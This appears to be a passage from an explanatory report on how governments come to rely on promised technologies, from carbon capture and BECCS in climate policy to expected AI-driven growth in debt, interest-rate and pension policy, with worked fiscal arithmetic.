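| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration in the air | Carbon capture, then BECCS | Deployment was negligible |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Stay within a carbon budget | BECCS in most models | BECCS remained largely imaginary |
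| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More kinds of carbon removal | Still unproven when they wrote |

They expect the next promised technology to be one that reflects sunlight, because cooling the planet directly could in theory meet a temperature target.

In McLaren and Markusson's account, each technology first appears as a way to make the target cheaper. Governments then do less than the target requires, and the plan can no longer work without the technology. Carbon capture is the clearest case of harm. Companies built new coal and gas plants that they described as ready for carbon capture, and the promise of fitting the equipment later made the plants easier to justify. McLaren and Markusson accept that scientists and modellers may have made these promises in good faith, and they don't accuse anyone of lying.

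This is mitigation deterrence, in which the prospect of a future technology weakens present emissions cuts. Causation is hard to show because cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular throughout these years, and governments might have done just as little if nobody had thought of BECCS. McLaren and Markusson themselves explain that modellers turned to carbon removal because emissions had continued to rise, so the promise was a result of delay as well as a possible cause of it.

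They are fairly open about these limits. They write that the patterns are "not tightly correlated", take their national examples mainly from the UK, and say that targets, models and promises influence one another. Lancaster University, their employer, was less careful in its press release, *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet*, where a caption says that technological promises have delayed climate action.

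Solar power was also a technological promise in 1992, and it came true, but it plays almost no part in their history. Because their examples are mostly disappointments, they can't show how often promises disappoint. To show that promises cause delay, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as comparing similar governments when only some had received scenarios containing BECCS.

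### Experiments on mitigation deterrence

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on members of the public, with mixed results.

Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 adults in the United States, some of whom first read about carbon removal, either in general or in a particular form. Reading about carbon removal in general, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), or machines that capture carbon from the air made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported emissions cuts less. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about new forests did not have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for emissions cuts.

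This is evidence of deterrence, but the effect was indirect. The information lowered support by changing how threatened people felt, and in some groups it also raised support in other ways, which partly offset the drop. The survey also measured what people said they supported, which they could say without giving anything up.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend real money on emissions reductions, after telling some of them about spraying reflective particles to cool the planet. Those who were told about the spraying paid for more reductions than the others. The data suggest that they found it alarming and wanted to make it less necessary.

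The two results are compatible if people react to how frightening the remedy is, because a machine that removes carbon dioxide sounds more reassuring than a fleet of aircraft that dims the sun.

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. In each group, one player acted as the policymaker and decided whether to use geoengineering, while the rest acted as citizens and decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers wrongly expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering, which left everyone worse off.

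None of these experiments tests the claim that matters most for the climate budget. A finance minister who needs to save $2 billion has a much stronger motive than a survey participant to believe in a future rescue. The citizens in the game couldn't lobby the policymaker, as a coal company could. The experiments are good evidence that information about a new remedy doesn't automatically make the public give up on emissions cuts. They provide little evidence about its effect on governments and industries, where McLaren and Markusson locate the problem in their history.

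### What carries over to AI

The argument about inertia applies almost unchanged to AI, because AI would have to work with the same power plants and buildings. If robots allowed people to rebuild energy systems much faster, D would fall. In Ha-Duong and colleagues' model, reducing D from 50 years to 20 lowers the extra cost of delay from 70% to 25% for the 450 ppm limit. Delay would still be expensive, and the government would have to be sure of the robots before counting on them.

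AI strengthens the case for waiting in one respect. AI companies are spending enormous sums for reasons that have little to do with climate policy, so if their systems discover a better battery, they will do so whether or not the government cuts emissions. This is close to the case where technology improves by itself, in which the best policy is to postpone more of the expensive cuts. Solar power shows the limits of this reasoning. Research was the largest single cause of its fall in cost, but companies also needed customers before they would build large factories. Even if an AI could do the research for a better battery in a month, somebody would still have to buy the first expensive ones.

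The disappointments of nuclear power, carbon capture and BECCS don't show that AI will disappoint too. Carbon capture was a single technology, and its supporters could do little if it stayed expensive. An AI that could do research might try many approaches and abandon the bad ones. Advances in AI have also repeatedly come sooner than forecasters expected in recent years, whereas carbon capture has repeatedly come later or not at all.

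The history of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) is a warning that plans can come to depend on a technology people only hope will work. Modelers first included BECCS to lower the cost of mitigation, and within about a decade most 2°C scenarios depended on it. Policy could come to depend on AI in the same way if officials assumed that it would make mitigation 10% cheaper, cut the budget by 10%, and later found that they could meet the target only if the assumption held.

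Reliance on AI would be harder to check than reliance on BECCS was. The scenarios specified how many tonnes BECCS would remove and by when, so critics such as Fuss and colleagues could compare those figures with the available land and the number of working plants. The claim that "AI will solve it" gives no tonnage or date. McLaren and Markusson want modellers to show what happens if a technology falls short. The government could do the same by publishing two versions of its emissions plan, one with the help it expects from AI and one without. The difference between them would be the number of tonnes it was relying on AI to deliver.

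## Public debt, interest rates and pensions

Ministers who expect AI to enlarge the economy can put off tax rises and pension reform for the same reason they might put off emissions cuts. People who say AI will solve climate change rarely estimate how many tonnes of emissions it will cut, but a government that expects AI to make it richer has to put a figure in its budget. Every long-term budget forecasts economic growth, part of which will come from technology that companies have yet to adopt.

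### Musk on debt and retirement

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in November 2025 that AI and robots were the only way to deal with the US national debt, then just over $38 trillion. He also predicted that they would cause a general fall in prices within three years, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive US debt crisis*. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that without them the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt".

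Fortune reported that the debt had reached $39.5 trillion by July 2026. Inflation hit a three-year high of 3.8% in October, according to Gulf News' *Inflation bites*. Musk's three-year forecast of deflation runs until late 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

Musk wants the government to curb the deficit while it waits for AI and robots. He said he had hoped his work cutting federal spending would buy time for them to arrive. He also endorsed Warren Buffett's idea of barring members of Congress from re-election whenever the deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, according to Fortune. A similar climate policy would cut emissions sharply until the technology was ready.

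His advice on pensions comes much closer to relying on an intelligence explosion. Fortune reported that in January 2026 he told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter", provided his predictions about AI and robots come true.

Even then, the advice might be bad. If machines did nearly all the work, the income would go to whoever owned them, and many people own shares in companies through a pension fund. People without savings would depend on the government to share the proceeds. The columnist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist and has bet on AI by owning an index fund, replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

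If Musk is wrong, people who put off saving will have to save much more each year to catch up. Someone who saves $5,000 a year for 20 years at a 4% return has about $149,000 at the end. Someone who waits ten years to see whether he is right has to save about $12,400 a year over the next ten to reach the same sum.

### Warsh on interest rates

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, made the more conventional argument that if AI lets companies produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the Fed can keep interest rates lower. In November 2025, shortly before President Trump chose him, Warsh wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh’s AI optimism put him in a corner*. MarketWatch's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026) says he based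 much of his case for rate cuts on this prediction. Supporters point to the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan held off raising rates during a productivity boom.

The difficulty is that companies building data centres need chips, copper and electricity now, while the productivity gains come later. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for part of the inflation. Tariffs and the Iran war have also raised prices, so the year's inflation doesn't refute Warsh's argument about the longer run.

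As chairman, Warsh has not acted on that argument. In September 2026 the Fed voted unanimously for its first rate rise in three years (Roytburg 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). It left rates at 3.75 to 4% in October, and markets expect another rise on 9 December. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) asked whether AI would bring a sustained rise in productivity and, if so, when. He said his productivity task force's recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions.

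Before taking office, Warsh wanted policy to count on AI. Fed staff under him have now begun to model how AI could change the economy, including scenarios in which it displaces workers or disappoints investors, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*.

### What official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumes in its February 2026 forecast that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. By 2036 that makes the economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise be. Even with this boost, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that growth after inflation will average only 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

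An economy 1% larger does little for the budget. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts revenue of $8.3 trillion in 2036, or 17.8% of GDP. If the government collected the same share of the extra output, it would gain about $83 billion that year, when CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion. Even with AI's help, CBO expects the debt held by the public to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. (Musk's larger dollar figures include money that the government owes to its own trust funds.)

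Somewhat faster growth would reduce the debt only slightly. Third Way, another think tank, combined estimates from CBO and the Penn Wharton Budget Model and found that AI could make the economy about 1.9% larger by 2035 and the debt about $435 billion smaller. The debt will be more than $50 trillion by then. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* projects that changes in trade policy up to July 2026 will add $0.9 trillion to deficits over ten years, about twice what AI would save.

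CBO also tests how sensitive its forecast is to the economy in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*. All four scenarios are unfavourable, and each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported that Trump's economic team believed in an earlier, more hopeful CBO scenario with a larger boost from AI, and expected deregulation and AI to raise growth and reduce debt.

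CBO's forecast of 0.1 points is for AI that spreads at an ordinary pace. CBO settled its economic assumptions in late 2025, and the figure could easily prove too low. It is a poor guide to the effects of an intelligence explosion, just as the IEA's 5% is a poor guide to the emissions that a superintelligence could save.

### How much growth would stabilise the debt

Economists measure debt against GDP because a larger economy can support a larger debt. The ratio changes each year by roughly

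(i − g)d + primary deficit

Here d is the debt ratio, i is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of GDP, with inflation included in both i and g. The primary deficit is what the government borrows for everything except interest. Interest adds to the debt, while GDP growth lowers the debt ratio.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5% and the primary deficit is 3% of GDP. If nominal GDP grows by 4% a year, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises by 2.5 percentage points a year. The ratio holds steady only if nominal GDP grows by about 6.5%. With inflation at 2%, that means real growth of 4.5%, two and a half times CBO's forecast.

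The required growth rate is slightly lower on CBO's own figures for 2026. They imply an average interest rate of about 3.2% and a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP, so growth of about 5.8% would be enough. CBO forecasts long-run growth of about 3.8%, including 2% inflation. AI would have to add the missing two percentage points, about 20 times the contribution CBO assumes.

That is a lot to expect from ordinary technology but very little to expect from an intelligence explosion. If real growth reached 10% and nothing else changed, the debt ratio in the example would fall by about 5.5 points in the first year. Fast enough growth could therefore solve the problem, as Musk says, but he is wrong that nothing else could. With growth at 3.8%, a government could hold the ratio steady by cutting its primary deficit from 3% of GDP to 0.3%. The tax rises and spending cuts would equal about 15% of US federal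 revenue. They would be painful, but well within a parliament's power to pass.

His prediction of deflation also weakens his case, because falling prices make old debts harder to repay. If real output grew by 8% a year while prices fell by 2%, GDP in dollars would grow by only about 6%, just short of the required 6.5%.

### Why fast growth may raise interest rates

The analysis so far holds the interest rate at 3.5% whatever happens to growth, but faster growth would probably raise it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect AI to be very profitable want to borrow more. Both push interest rates up. Nouriel Roubini makes a similar objection to Warsh in a 2026 article, arguing that if AI lowers inflation through faster growth, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates need to be higher, even if nominal rates are not.

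The Ramsey formula used earlier for climate damage gives an idea of the size. With its η at 1, one extra point of growth raises the real interest rate by one point, and with η at 1.5 it raises the rate by one and a half. Governments get some relief because much of their old debt pays a fixed rate until it comes due. In this invented example, growth and the rate on new debt both rise by three points:

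| | Average interest rate | GDP growth | Primary deficit | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 3.5% | 4% | 3% | +2.5 points |
| Early in the boom | 3.5% | 7% | 3% | −0.5 points |
| After refinancing all the old debt | 6.5% | 7% | 3% | +2.5 points |

The boom helps for a few years, and then the debt ratio rises as fast as before. If interest rates rose by only half as much as growth, the ratio in the last row would still rise, but by 1 point a year. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner projects a smaller rise in rates but a worse result. It says faster productivity growth would raise the real interest rate in 2035 from 2.53% to 3.04%, and the deficit from 7.2% to 7.9% of GDP, partly because of health spending. These results depend heavily on their assumptions, which nobody has tested on growth as fast as an intelligence explosion might bring.

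The effect of a productivity boom on interest rates depends partly on whether people expect it. Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that a surprise boom, as in 1995, leaves room for lower rates. If everybody already expects the boom, as in 1999, people spend the gains in advance and the Fed may have to raise rates, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026).

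AI could raise a government's interest costs years before it raises tax revenue. The yield on ten-year US government debt rose above 5% on 1 December 2026, according to the German article *Fed unter Warsh* (2026). Inflation from other causes explains much of the rise, but investors also expect higher rates because AI adds to demand. If rates stayed one percentage point higher on a debt of 100% of GDP, the government would eventually pay an extra 1% of GDP in interest every year, whether or not AI produced the expected growth.

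### Taxes on wages

Growth brings in less tax if the gains go mainly to the owners of machines. The US government expects to collect revenue equal to 17.5% of GDP in 2026, including 8.6 percentage points from individual income taxes, 5.7 from payroll taxes and only 1.3 from corporate income taxes.

Suppose a country taxes wages at 25% and profits at 10%, and wages are 60% of GDP, so it collects 19% of GDP in tax. If AI shifts ten points of GDP from wages to profits, revenue falls to 17.5%. The primary deficit rises from 3% to 4.5% of GDP, and the growth needed to stabilise the debt rises from 6.5% to 8%. Support for people who had lost their jobs would increase the deficit further, as would pensions if better medicine helped people live longer.

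Growth also greatly improves the public finances. If public spending other than interest is 20% of GDP and the government holds it constant after inflation, a 10% rise in real output reduces it to about 18.2% of GDP. That saving would more than cover the lost wage taxes. The government could also tax profits more heavily. But voters who see the economy booming may want better hospitals and larger pensions, and the owners of the machines may move their profits abroad.

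Pensions are more exposed than the rest of the budget. Payroll taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, the US state pension, and CBO expects the program's retirement fund to run out in 2032. The law would then limit benefits to the money coming in, cutting them by an average of about 28%, according to CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). To prevent this, AI would have to raise wages within six years. If the gains from AI went mostly to profits, they could stabilise the national debt and still leave the pension fund empty, unless Congress moved money into it from the rest of the budget.

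### Which decisions a government can take back

Fiscal mistakes are usually easier to correct than climate mistakes, though they hurt different people:

| Decision made in hope of AI | What the government can change later | What it can't undo | Who loses if the growth doesn't come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower interest rates early | The rate, at the Fed's next meeting | The price rises people have already paid for | Mostly people with few assets |
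| Borrow instead of raising taxes | Taxes and spending | The interest it has paid | Later taxpayers and users of public services |
| Postpone pension reform | Contributions and benefits | The years in which people could have saved more | Pensioners with little other income |
| Postpone emissions cuts | The mitigation budget | Extinctions and other permanent damage | People everywhere, including in countries that had no say |

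Warsh himself made the first row's point in August, when he said that working Americans, not "the financial high-fliers", would suffer if the Fed misjudged inflation.

Of the four, borrowing is where a mistaken bet on rapid growth does the least harm. If a government borrows $100 billion at 3.5% and pays nothing back for 20 years, it will owe about $199 billion. But if GDP grows by 3.8% a year, that debt will be about 6% smaller relative to the economy than when the government took it on. Waiting to repay a single loan can therefore cost little, so a much smaller chance of rapid growth can justify it than would be needed to justify waiting to cut emissions.

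This holds only while growth exceeds the interest rate and lenders remain confident. A government that runs a primary deficit every year keeps adding new debt, and the Center for American Progress notes that a high debt ratio magnifies any gap between interest and growth. If lenders lose confidence, interest rates can jump within weeks and force the government to cut spending during a recession. Nobody knows how much debt would cause this.

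Mistakes in pension policy are harder to correct because people need time to prepare. A government can raise benefits within a year if AI makes it rich, but a 66-year-old who learns in 2032 that the government can't pay the promised pension has little time left to save. The cautious course is to legislate the reform now and promise to relax it once any extra revenue from AI has come in.

The comparison also affects the mitigation budget. If a government is short of money and hopes for an AI boom, it would usually do better to borrow for new power lines than to cancel them to keep its debt down, provided lenders are still willing. A boom would make the loan easy to repay. Without one, the government would owe more money, but it would have the power lines and lower emissions.
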